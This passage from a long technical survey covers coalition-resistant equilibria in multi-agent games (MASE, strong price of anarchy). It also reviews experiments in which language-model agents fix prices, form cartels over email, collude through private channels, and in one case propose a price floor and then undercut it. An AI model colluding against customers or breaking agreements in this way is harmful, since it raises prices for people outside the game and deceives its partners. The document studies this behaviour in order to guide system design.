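where |S| is the number of members, i runs over the members and a runs over all the cells. The coalition exploitability of π is the largest value of G over all coalitions and all their possible changes. A MASE is a π that makes this value as small as possible:

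minimise over π: max G(S, rₛ) over all S and rₛ.

The analyst can write this as a linear program with one extra variable, w:

minimise w
subject to w ≥ G(S, rₛ) for every coalition S and every rₛ,
π(a) ≥ 0 for every cell a, and Σₐ π(a) = 1.

The first set of conditions keeps w at or above every coalition's average gain, so the minimum w is the lowest achievable coalition exploitability. The payoffs are constants, so each condition is linear in the probabilities, and standard software can solve the program if the game is small.

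Unlike the test for strong equilibrium, the program needs to consider only pure deviations. A coalition here is raising a single number, and the average gain from a randomised deviation can't exceed the gain from the best pure deviation in the mix.

A MASE always exists. The possible values of π form a closed and bounded set, and the largest gain changes continuously with π, so by Weierstrass's extreme value theorem it reaches a minimum in that set. That minimum need not be zero. If the whole group counts as a coalition, exploitability can't be negative, because the group could always switch to the cell with the highest total payoff. It is zero only if the device already achieves that total, as when everyone adopts protocol J in the earlier three-agent game.

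### The Prisoner's Dilemma again

The table applies the formula to the two downloading agents, whose payoffs are 0.6 each if both cooperate, 0.2 each if both defect, and 1 and 0 if only one defects.

| Joint strategy | Best gain for one agent alone | Best average gain for the pair | Coalition exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
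| Each tosses a private coin | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A shared coin picks which one defects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the shared coin, each agent's expected payoff is 0.5. An agent that always defects gets 1 when the other cooperates and 0.2 when the other defects, which averages 0.6. If both always cooperate, each also gets 0.6. An agent therefore gains 0.1 whether it deviates alone or together with the other.

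The shared coin is the MASE, and mutual defection and mutual cooperation each have four times its coalition exploitability. The coin gives the agents a total payoff of 1, compared with 0.4 for mutual defection and 1.2 for mutual cooperation.

### The correlator and the deviator

The linear program has only five variables for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it grows quickly with the number of agents. With 30 agents and two options each, it has more than a billion probabilities and about 206 trillion conditions on w. Considering only single agents and pairs would cut the conditions to 1,800 but would not reduce the number of probabilities.

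Liu and colleagues avoid listing the probabilities by treating the problem as a game between two fictional players. The correlator chooses a cell, and the deviator chooses a coalition and a change of behaviour. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain, which the correlator tries to keep low. When both play as well as they can, the correlator's mixture of cells is a MASE.

This game also gives a short proof that 0.1 is the lowest possible value in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the deviator chooses "A defects" a quarter of the time, "B defects" a quarter of the time and "both cooperate" half the time. If the correlator picks mutual cooperation, the first two choices gain 0.4 each and the third gains nothing, so the deviator averages 0.2. If the correlator picks mutual defection, only the third choice gains, and the average is again 0.2. If the correlator picks a cell where only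 one agent defects, the cooperating agent gains 0.2 a quarter of the time and the pair gains 0.1 half the time, for an average of 0.1. The deviator therefore averages at least 0.1 whatever the correlator does.

In larger games, the algorithm has the two players learn by repeated play. In each round, each player chooses the option that would have done best against the opponent's past choices, after adding random noise to the scores. Without the noise, the players might keep overreacting to each other. Each choice is a single cell or a single deviation, so the program never has to store a billion probabilities. After many rounds, the device can pick at random from the cells that the correlator chose. The gap between this mixture and a true MASE shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

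### Which games are manageable

Even a single round may be slow, because the correlator has to find the best of a billion cells. It can do this quickly if the agents' payoffs depend on one another only locally.

To measure this, Liu and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each agent and a line between any two agents that affect the same agent's payoff. They then cover the graph with small overlapping groups of agents, arranged in a tree so that every line falls inside some group. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. The algorithm works through the tree one group at a time, recording the best result for each combination of choices within a group and requiring the choices of shared agents to match between neighbouring groups.

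Suppose 30 agents form a supply chain, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of the agents directly before and after it. Groups of three consecutive agents cover the graph, so the treewidth is 2. If each agent has two options, the algorithm considers only eight combinations per group. But if all 30 agents use the same server, each one affects everyone's payoff. The treewidth is then 29, and the method saves no computation.

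The researchers prove that no algorithm can do much better, under a common assumption called the strong exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, the assumption is that no method for deciding whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every assignment. Their proof turns the problem of colouring a map or network into a game. One set of players picks the colours of the points, and each line between two points has its own player, who gets 1 if the colours at its ends differ. If a valid colouring exists, a MASE will reveal one. A fast algorithm for finding a MASE would therefore also solve the colouring problem quickly, which the hypothesis rules out.

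Finding even an approximate MASE is NP-hard in general, including when only single agents can deviate. An efficient algorithm can find a correlated strategy from which no single agent gains by ignoring the device, but a MASE has to achieve the lowest possible gain, which may be well below zero when the whole group isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues show that achieving this minimum can be as hard as dividing goods by lottery so that the worst-off person expects as much as possible.

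The deviator examines every coalition on the list, so checking also takes longer as the number of coalitions grows. An analyst studying many agents still needs a short list of feasible coalitions, or a size limit like the one in k-strong equilibrium.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared their MASE algorithm with four standard methods in which each agent learns separately from its own payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four standard methods ended at mutual defection. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and a hunter who switches from hares to the stag alone gets only 0.1. The standard methods settled on hares, although the pair could double its payoff by switching together. MASE settled on the stag, where no coalition can gain by switching.

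In another of their games, three drivers choose between two roads. The slow road is worth 0.25 to each user. The fast road is worth 1 to a lone user, 0.5 to each of two users and nothing if all three use it. Suppose the shared device sends one driver down the fast road half the time and two the other half, chosen at random. The largest average gain per driver from deviating is then about 0.04, whether one driver, a pair or all three deviate. No other joint strategy has a lower coalition exploitability. Here too, the MASE algorithm achieved lower coalition exploitability and a higher total payoff than the standard methods.

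The researchers also generated larger games at random, some with as many as 100 agents. Each agent interacted with one to three others on average, and the experiment considered only deviations by single agents and pairs. If two agents don't interact, their average gain from deviating together can't exceed the larger of the gains they could get by deviating alone, so the program only had to check pairs that do interact. With 30 agents and one interaction each on average, it had to check about 15 of the 435 possible pairs.

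As these games grew, the largest average gain available to a single agent or a pair increased under the standard methods. Pairs could be expected to exploit these methods, which don't try to prevent joint deviations. The trend matters more, because it suggests that passing a test for lone deviations is less reassuring in a larger system. It is uncertain how far this applies to deployed agents, since the payoffs were random numbers and the agents followed simple learning rules.

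### Limits of the method

A MASE is useful only if the agents obey the shared device, and they may have good reason not to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent told to cooperate can infer that the other will defect, so it expects 0 if it obeys and 0.2 if it doesn't. The formula gives a gain of only 0.1 because it averages over both instructions. In other games, the formula can miss a gain altogether, because it covers only agents that ignore their instructions, not agents that read them and then respond.

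Without enforcement, self-interested agents that play once would therefore go back to mutual defection. A penalty of 0.2 for each disobeyed instruction would be enough to prevent this. It would cancel the lone agent's gain from refusing to cooperate. It would also cancel the pair's gain from always cooperating, because each time one of the two would have to disobey an instruction to defect. If the device always told both agents to cooperate, the total payoff would be higher, but the penalty would have to be 0.4.

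An operator that worries more about single agents than about groups can give more weight to what a single agent gains by deviating. Liu and colleagues show that when only deviations by single agents and by the whole group count, varying the weights yields the best available trade-offs between a lone agent's gain and the total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving a lone agent nothing to gain means accepting mutual defection and a total of 0.4. Allowing a gain of 0.05 raises the total to 0.7, and allowing 0.1 raises it to 1. After that the total rises more slowly, and reaching its maximum of 1.2 means allowing a gain of 0.4.

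The method also counts deviations that would not last. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, so its exploitability of 0.4 overstates the risk for agents that can't make binding agreements. An analyst can correct for this by leaving the pair off the list of coalitions, which reduces the exploitability to zero.

Averaging causes a different problem, because a coalition's total can rise while one of its members loses. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both choose x. If both choose y, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. Any other combination gives them nothing. Both choosing x is a strong equilibrium, since the second agent wouldn't agree to switch. But switching would raise the pair's total from 4 to 6, so this outcome has an exploitability of 1 under the formula. In the MASE, both choose y, which halves the second agent's payoff.

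This is reasonable if the first agent can pay the second, or if one owner collects both payoffs. Otherwise, the analyst needs a measure that counts a deviation only when every member gains. Gatti and colleagues use one in their approximate strong equilibrium, which counts only group deviations that benefit all members and requires that none of them gains more than a small amount ε. The linear program does not work with such a measure, because a coalition's smallest individual gain is not a linear function of the probabilities. Liu and colleagues leave open how hard it is to minimise that smallest gain.

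Averaging also assumes that a unit of payoff means the same for every agent. If one agent's score runs from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, the first will dominate the average of any coalition they form, and rescaling either score may change the MASE.

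## What experiments with AI agents have measured

Only experiments can show whether real agents would notice a gain from deviating together, agree on a plan and stick to it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where the group deviation is price fixing.

### Price fixing as a group deviation

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, simulate a market in which sellers of the same product set prices simultaneously in every period. Each unit costs a seller $1, and buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller as the gap between prices widens. With two sellers, the Nash equilibrium of a single period is for both to charge about $1.47. The demand formula gives these profits per potential buyer:

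| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge $1.80 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Seller 1 charges $1.61, seller 2 charges $1.80 | 0.364 | 0.223 |

Both sellers would gain by raising their prices from $1.47 to $1.80, so charging $1.47 is not a strong equilibrium of the single-period game. But an agreement to charge $1.80 is not self-enforcing, because either seller could then gain by cutting its price to $1.61. Charging $1.47 is therefore coalition-proof, like mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

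Repetition can keep the higher price in place. Suppose the sellers use grim trigger, returning to $1.47 forever after any undercutting. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the competitive profit. If δ is the weight a seller puts on the next period, collusion lasts when both sellers have

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

For the profits in the table, this threshold is about 0.26, so even fairly impatient sellers could sustain a price of $1.80.

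Buyers pay more under a cartel, but none of the tests count their losses because buyers are not players in this game. Prices that harm every customer can therefore be Pareto-efficient among the sellers and part of a strong equilibrium of the repeated game, so an analyst who wants low prices should prefer that the cartel fail the test.

Concern about such cartels predates language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Pairs of these programs learned, without exchanging messages, to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that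 language models also charged more than the competitive price, by an amount that depended on the wording of the prompt.

Some evidence also comes from real markets, in a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This is consistent with the programs coordinating, since a lone adopter's program would have no other to coordinate with.

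### How the number of sellers matters

Keppo and colleagues ran their market with copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. In each period, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plan it had written the period before, but not the demand formula. The prompt told patient agents to use δ = 0.95 and impatient ones to use δ = 0, which gives future profits no weight. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. Each condition had ten runs.

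Two impatient agents settled at the competitive price of $1.47, and two patient agents settled at $1.80, which is 22% higher. The researchers also compared larger groups' prices with $1.47, but the Nash price falls as sellers join because competition increases. The last two columns below show the results of the same demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Nash price for that number | Above that Nash price |
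|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers did well, since $2.00 is also the price that maximises their joint profit. With four, prices took more than twice as long to converge, and with five they never converged. The five-seller figure is the average of the lowest price in the final period, so the other sellers were charging at least as much. Larger groups clearly found it harder to coordinate, but five sellers were not pricing competitively, although the 3% figure might suggest that they were.

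### How differences between sellers matter

Pairs of different agents usually colluded less than the two patient agents. A patient agent paired with an impatient one charged 10% more than the competitive price on average. The threshold formula doesn't explain even this smaller increase. It predicts no collusion in this pair, because the impatient agent, with δ = 0, always prefers to undercut.

In another condition, only one of two patient sellers could see its rival's past prices. The average price was 7% above the competitive level. In the researchers' model, a seller that undercuts escapes punishment unless its rival notices, which happens with probability ρ. The threshold for δ becomes

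(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

With the profits above, the level of patience required rises from 0.26 when the rival is certain to notice a deviation to 0.42 when it notices half the time. If the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough. The experiment produced similar results. In one run, the seller without price data stayed at $1.60 while the other seller tested higher prices, got no response and settled at $1.55.

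Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also prevented stable collusion. Prices never converged, ending 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program's prices kept jumping.

A difference in model size had little overall effect. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, prices took 458 periods to converge instead of 195, but still ended 21% above the competitive level. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one learned to follow. The two models came from the same family, so this result is weak evidence about sellers that use models from different companies.

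### Instructions against collusion

The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged $2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. At $2.31, each earns 0.239 per potential buyer, barely more than the 0.223 it would earn by competing. Both would earn 0.337 if they cut their prices together to $1.92, so the outcome fails a group test even when only the sellers are considered.

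The researchers then told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient agents charged $1.04, just above cost. This price is good for buyers, but it isn't an equilibrium of the pricing game, because each seller earns about 0.02 per potential buyer and could earn nearly 0.08 by raising its own price to $1.32, without its rival's agreement.

The instruction seems to have made the agents give up profits they could have earned without colluding. It may not be the only cause of such low prices, because two impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged $1.05 without it. A model that followed the instruction but was better at maximising its profit would probably charge closer to $1.47. The experiment shows that a short instruction can change behaviour greatly, but not that competitive pricing is stable among agents that receive one.

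### Checking whether anyone enforces the cartel

Sellers may charge high prices without any enforcement, because they have misjudged the market or follow a fixed rule such as charging twice their cost. Tran and Yu (2026) test for enforcement in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by making one seller cheat. They copy a running market, lower one seller's price by 10% for a single period, and compare the rival's later prices in the copy and the original. Both versions use the same random seeds to minimize other causes of difference.

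Even a seller that cares only about current profit responds to a competitor's price cut by lowering its own price by 29% to 44% as much, because its best price depends on what competitors charge. Such a response is therefore not necessarily punishment. Tran and Yu look for a response larger than this and check whether the original price cut is still profitable.

Q-learning programs passed this check in the pricing game. They responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the original cut, and the cheating seller lost money. Among nine language-model pricing agents that the researchers prompted but did not train, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

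The check also casts doubt on an older kind of evidence for punishment. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from the way a seller's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, when they prompted it to care only about the current period. An agent with that goal has no reason to punish. Written reasoning is also unreliable evidence of punishment, since some open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

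In their clearest comparison, they trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. Some copies trained against a rival that always matched the agent's last price, and others against one that often undercut it. When copies with the same training then played each other, both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one seller cut its price by 10%, the rival in the first kind of pair did not respond and the cut was profitable, but the rival in the second kind matched the cut and the seller that made it lost money.

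The first pair fails even a test for deviations by a single agent, though the two pairs look equally stable from prices alone. The second isn't fully stable either, because price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs that punished a 10% cut at all.

This check comes close to a full test for strong equilibrium when there are only two sellers, because a pair that already earns the highest joint profit can't gain by changing prices together. With three sellers, two could join to undercut the third. Tran and Yu forced only one seller at a time to cut its price, so they didn't test for joint undercutting.

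### Agreements that fall apart

Sellers in these pricing experiments could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, lets agents email each other in its simulated vending-machine business. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines under pseudonyms for a simulated year.

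All three agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) summarises. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. The other two would have done better to reject the deal. The agreement was a joint deviation from competitive pricing, but coalition-proof equilibrium doesn't count such deviations because a member can gain by breaking the deal.

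GPT-5.6 Sol finished the round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. One round isn't enough to tell how much the broken promise contributed to this result.

Models differ in how readily they start such deals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 also took part in cartels, but less than earlier models had. These counts are good evidence that recent models can find and propose profitable group deviations without being asked. The counts don't show how long the cartels lasted, which would matter more for a stability test.

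### Planning to collude and doing it

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate, unlike agents in a market, which are supposed to compete. In one of its tasks, each agent claims a software job. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs claimed, and falls with the agents' costs and with every duplicate claim. The score is a sum of individual rewards, so the researchers can calculate how well each agent did.

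If every agent cared only about the team's score, the joint strategy with the highest score would be a strong equilibrium, because no coalition could improve on it. A subgroup has reason to deviate only if its members want something else, such as higher rewards for themselves. COLOSSEUM tests for this by measuring how far the team falls short of its objective. Let F(x) be the team's score under joint strategy x, and x* the best joint strategy. The team's regret is

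F(x*) − F(x).

A coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices leave the team worse off by at least Δ. In practice, the researchers often measure this loss against the team's normal behaviour instead of a perfect solution.

This measure doesn't show who benefits, so the researchers also calculate each agent's own regret, the most it could have added to its reward by changing only its own action. Coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition members' average regret. Suppose two members have regrets of 1 and 3, and four outsiders have regrets of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The averages are 2 and 5, so the coalition advantage is 3.

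An agent's regret is its gain from deviating alone, as in a test for Nash equilibrium. Because coalition advantage is based on regret, it doesn't capture what members could gain by moving together. For instance, each agent has zero regret under mutual defection in the downloading game, even though the agents could gain by switching together. Coalition advantage can also rise because outsiders choose badly, even if the members gain nothing.

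In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents on a team a private channel and compared that team with one that had only a public channel. They repeated this for nineteen models. Another language model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with no private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's joint reward |
|---|---|---|
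| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first column is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because random variation alone would raise the coalition advantage of about half the models even if the channel had no effect. Across all nineteen models, the average increase without instructions was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The collusion rating rose by an average of 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). The private channel thus changed what the agents wrote but had no clear overall effect on how well the pair did.

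GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. The researchers ran it with 50 random seeds instead of 10, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for its high score in the first experiment.

Nakamura and colleagues call the gap between words and actions "collusion on paper". Some of this gap may come from lack of skill. When agents running Kimi K2 were told to collude, choosing first hardly helped them, although better actions were available. Lack of power may also contribute. In a simulated hospital system, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often had too few options to do so.

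The ratings may also exaggerate the gap. People and the rating model ranked conversations similarly on whether collusion had occurred, but agreed less on more specific questions about influence and manipulation. Some private messages between agents that had not been told to collude only divided up the work and avoided duplicates, which helps the whole team.

### Group gains that never come to a vote

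The clearest test of a group against an outsider is a voting experiment in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Each of three agents represents a different group and tries to get the best payoff for it. One agent proposes a plan, all three vote, and everyone gets a fallback payoff if the plan fails.

Under majority rule, any two of the three agents can replace the fallback with a plan that harms the third, if the plan reaches a vote, whereas unanimity requires all three to agree. In twelve games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions, copies of GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 proposals by majority vote, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, they passed only two of 24, and both benefited everyone. The vote was binding, as the core assumes agreements are, so the agents did not need to trust each other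 to carry out the plan.

Further games with Qwen3-Next-80B, all under unanimity, show why so few agreements passed. One of them offered these payoffs:

| Plan | Agent 1 (proposer) | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Agent 2's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Agent 1's proposal | 77 | 33 | 71 |

Agent 2 voted against the proposal, and everyone got the fallback. The fallback isn't in the core, because two other plans would have given all three agents more. Agent 1 could have had 57 if it had proposed the other compromise, but it asked for 77 and ended up with 41.

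In the final experiment, 54 of 60 games ended with the fallback, although every game offered two plans that benefited everyone. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, that number fell to 29. The failures came from the proposers' choices of plan. Across both versions, the voters passed all 37 proposals that helped everyone, and the agent that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83.

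An outcome that fails a group test can therefore last because no agent that can propose an alternative does so. This may offer little protection once stronger models are in use, since the proposer failed to work out how the others would vote.

### Choosing whom to work with

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied a kind of hedonic game in which agents sort themselves into groups. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, prepared to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, one agent could join another group or work alone. An episode ended when no agent preferred to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

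With a plain prompt asking which group the agent preferred, 41.8% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable division. A general instruction to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. The highest rate, 73.2%, came from a structured prompt that told the agent to compare the groups' skills, likely performance and coordination costs before choosing. With this prompt, agents also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% under the plain prompt.

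The 73.2% figure covers only moves by single agents. The researchers defined core stability but did not test for it, so in some of the episodes they counted as stable, two or more agents may have been better off leaving together. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Another problem is that the researchers decided whether an agent wanted to move by asking it three times and taking the majority answer, instead of comparing its payoffs. The paper's payoff formula gives different results. It divides a group's value by the number of members and deducts a large amount for coordination. Every agent would get at least 0.51 by working alone, but less than 0.20 in any group. Everyone working alone is therefore the only Nash-stable division, and it is also core-stable.

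In one episode that the paper presents as a success, a GPT-4 agent stops working alone and joins a pair because their skills complement its own. Its payoff under the formula falls from 0.57 to 0.04. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how consistently models state their preferences than about whether their groups would last if payoffs were at stake.

### How to test group deviations directly

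A single observed deviation can show that a joint strategy is unstable for the agents in question, but a lack of deviations is much weaker evidence that it is stable, because the agents may have missed a gain, as Ali's proposers did. To rule this out, an experimenter has to know each coalition's possible gains in advance, which is easiest in a small game with a known payoff table.

None of these experiments starts from a fixed joint strategy and lets every coalition leave it. They also do not show whether strong equilibrium or coalition-proof equilibrium better predicts what AI agents do. Moreno and Wooders's experiment did not settle this question for people either.

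A small change to the earlier protocol game would distinguish between the two tests. In the original version, any two agents can raise their payoffs from 1 to 3 by switching from O to J, and neither would then gain by switching back. In the new version, an agent using O gets 4 when exactly one other agent uses J. Two agents can still gain by switching together, but each would then do better by returning to O, which would leave its partner with nothing.

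"Everyone keeps O" is not a strong equilibrium in either version. It is coalition-proof in the new version but not in the original, because no profitable group deviation in the new version would be stable. An experimenter could let the agents exchange private messages before a single round of each version. Strong equilibrium would be the better guide to which arrangements are at risk if pairs switched to J about equally often in both versions, while coalition-proof equilibrium would be the better guide if they switched mainly in the original.

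## Choosing rules that make the wanted outcome stable

An operator that sets the rules of a system can change which outcomes withstand group deviations. It may want an agreement to last, such as one between agents sharing a server, or want a group to break up, such as sellers fixing prices. The same tools work for both aims because the tests for group stability don't measure how a group's success affects anyone outside the game.

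### Who counts as a player

The payoffs in the downloading game also fit two rival sellers that cooperate by keeping prices high. The table adds illustrative payoffs for the outsiders in each case.

| | Total for A and B | Other users, if A and B share a server | Customers, if A and B are sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only one defects | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

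When A and B move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, the total payoff, including outsiders' payoffs, rises from 0.4 to 2.2 if they share a server but falls from 1.6 to 1.2 if they are sellers.

The operator can count outsiders' payoffs when it decides which outcome it wants, but that alone doesn't change which outcomes are stable. Stability changes only if outsiders can act, for example by voting on a plan or paying an agent to leave the group.

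### The price of anarchy

In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a measure of how much a system loses when agents pursue their own interests. This measure, now called the price of anarchy, is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. When outcomes are measured in payoffs instead, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as the best possible outcome.

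*Strong price of anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) modifies the price of anarchy by replacing the worst Nash equilibrium with the worst strong equilibrium. The strong price of anarchy can't be higher than the ordinary one, since every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. It is defined only for games that have a strong equilibrium.

If only A and B count, the price of anarchy in the downloading game is 1.2/0.4 = 3, and the strong price of anarchy is undefined. If A and B are sellers and their customers count too, mutual defection is the best outcome and the price of anarchy is 1.

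One of the researchers' examples, with numbers filled in, shows how much waiting time group stability can save. Three agents each have a job to run, and each of three servers stores the data for a different job. A job takes 0.1 hours on the server with its data and 1 hour on any other. Agents on the same server all wait until its last job is done, and the operator wants to minimise the longest wait.

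Suppose agent 1 uses server 3, agent 2 uses server 1 and agent 3 uses server 2, so each waits an hour. If agent 1 moved to its own server, it would share it with agent 2's job and wait 1.1 hours. The others are in the same position, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In the best outcome, each waits 0.1 hours, so the price of anarchy is 10.

All three agents would gain by moving to their own servers together. The only strong equilibrium is the best outcome, so the strong price of anarchy is 1. Pairs can't fix the problem. If agents 1 and 2 move, agent 1 can have its server to itself, but agent 3 still occupies agent 2's server, so agent 2 can't get its wait below an hour. The price of anarchy therefore remains 10 when coalitions have at most two agents.

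Andelman and colleagues proved that in such scheduling games, with m servers and any number of jobs, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, but the strong price of anarchy is at most 2m − 1, or 5 for three servers. They concluded that the unlimited loss came from a lack of coordination, not from selfishness. If the servers are identical, however, the price of anarchy is at most 2, and requiring group stability doesn't improve the worst case.

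These results assume that coalitions don't randomise. If they do, many scheduling games have no strong equilibrium. For instance, with at least five identical servers and more than three times as many equal jobs as servers, some group of at most four agents can always gain by deviating.

### When coordination makes things worse

Coordination can also destroy a good outcome. The survey *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* gives an example from Bernheim and colleagues. Agents 1 and 2 each choose x or y, and agent 3 chooses left or right. The table lists the payoffs to agents 1, 2 and 3.

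| | Agent 3 plays left | Agent 3 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2 both play x** | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |
| **1 and 2 both play y** | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |
| **1 and 2 play differently** | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |

The outcome with payoffs of 0, 0 and 10 has the highest total and is a Nash equilibrium. But agents 1 and 2 can each gain 1 by switching to x together, which lowers agent 3's payoff by 15. If agent 3 expects them to do this, it plays right, and the payoffs are −1, −1 and 5, which is the only coalition-proof equilibrium outcome. The pair's ability to coordinate therefore reduces the total from 10 to 3 and leaves all three agents worse off.

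Andelman and colleagues also warn that more coordination is not always better. They cite studies of congestion games in which fixed coalitions each maximise their members' total payoff, and the overall result can be worse than without coalitions by an arbitrarily large factor.

### A guarantee that covers many games

An operator may not know the strong equilibria of a large game. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, give a condition that limits the loss without requiring anyone to find them. Let W(s) be the agents' total payoff under joint strategy s, and let OPT be the highest possible total. Choose a target joint strategy s* and line the agents up in some order. For each agent, calculate its payoff if it and everyone behind it switched to s* while those ahead kept to s. The game is (λ, μ)-coalitionally smooth if, for every s and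 every order, these payoffs add up to at least

λ·OPT − μ·W(s).

Every strong equilibrium then achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the highest possible total.

The proof chooses the order cleverly. If s is a strong equilibrium and all the agents considered switching to s*, at least one would not gain. Put that agent at the front of the line. If the remaining agents considered switching without it, at least one of them would not gain, so put that one next, and so on. Each agent now gets at least as much under s as in the calculation above. Adding up the payoffs gives

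W(s) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W(s),

and rearranging this gives the guarantee.

λ and μ are both 1 in the broad class of games where adding an agent never lowers the total and every agent gets at least the amount its presence adds. In the calculation, each agent's payoff is then at least the amount by which the total would fall if that agent went back to s. As the agents go back one by one, the total falls from OPT to W(s), so these amounts add up to OPT − W(s).

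A strong equilibrium in such a game achieves at least half the highest possible total, but a Nash equilibrium among n agents may achieve as little as 1/n of it, which is 5% for 20 agents.

Bachrach and colleagues also cover smooth games that have no strong equilibrium, using a process in which groups keep forming and choosing whatever maximises their members' total payoff. In the long run, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 20 agents, this factor is about 3.6, which reduces a guarantee of 50% to about 14%.

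These totals leave out anyone who isn't a player. If the players are sellers, a high guarantee means that a stable cartel earns most of the profit it could earn.

### Agents with a common objective

Agents on a team with one owner may all have the team's total as their payoff. The joint strategy with the highest total is then a k-strong equilibrium for every k, but the team can get stuck at a worse equilibrium if only small groups can coordinate.

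Suppose tasks X and Y are worth 1 each, and doing a task twice adds nothing. Agent 1 can do either task, while agent 2 can do X or stay idle. If agent 1 does X and agent 2 is idle, the total is 1. Agent 1 can't raise it by switching to Y, because X would go undone, and agent 2 can't raise it by duplicating X. If agent 1 switches to Y and agent 2 switches to X together, the total is 2.

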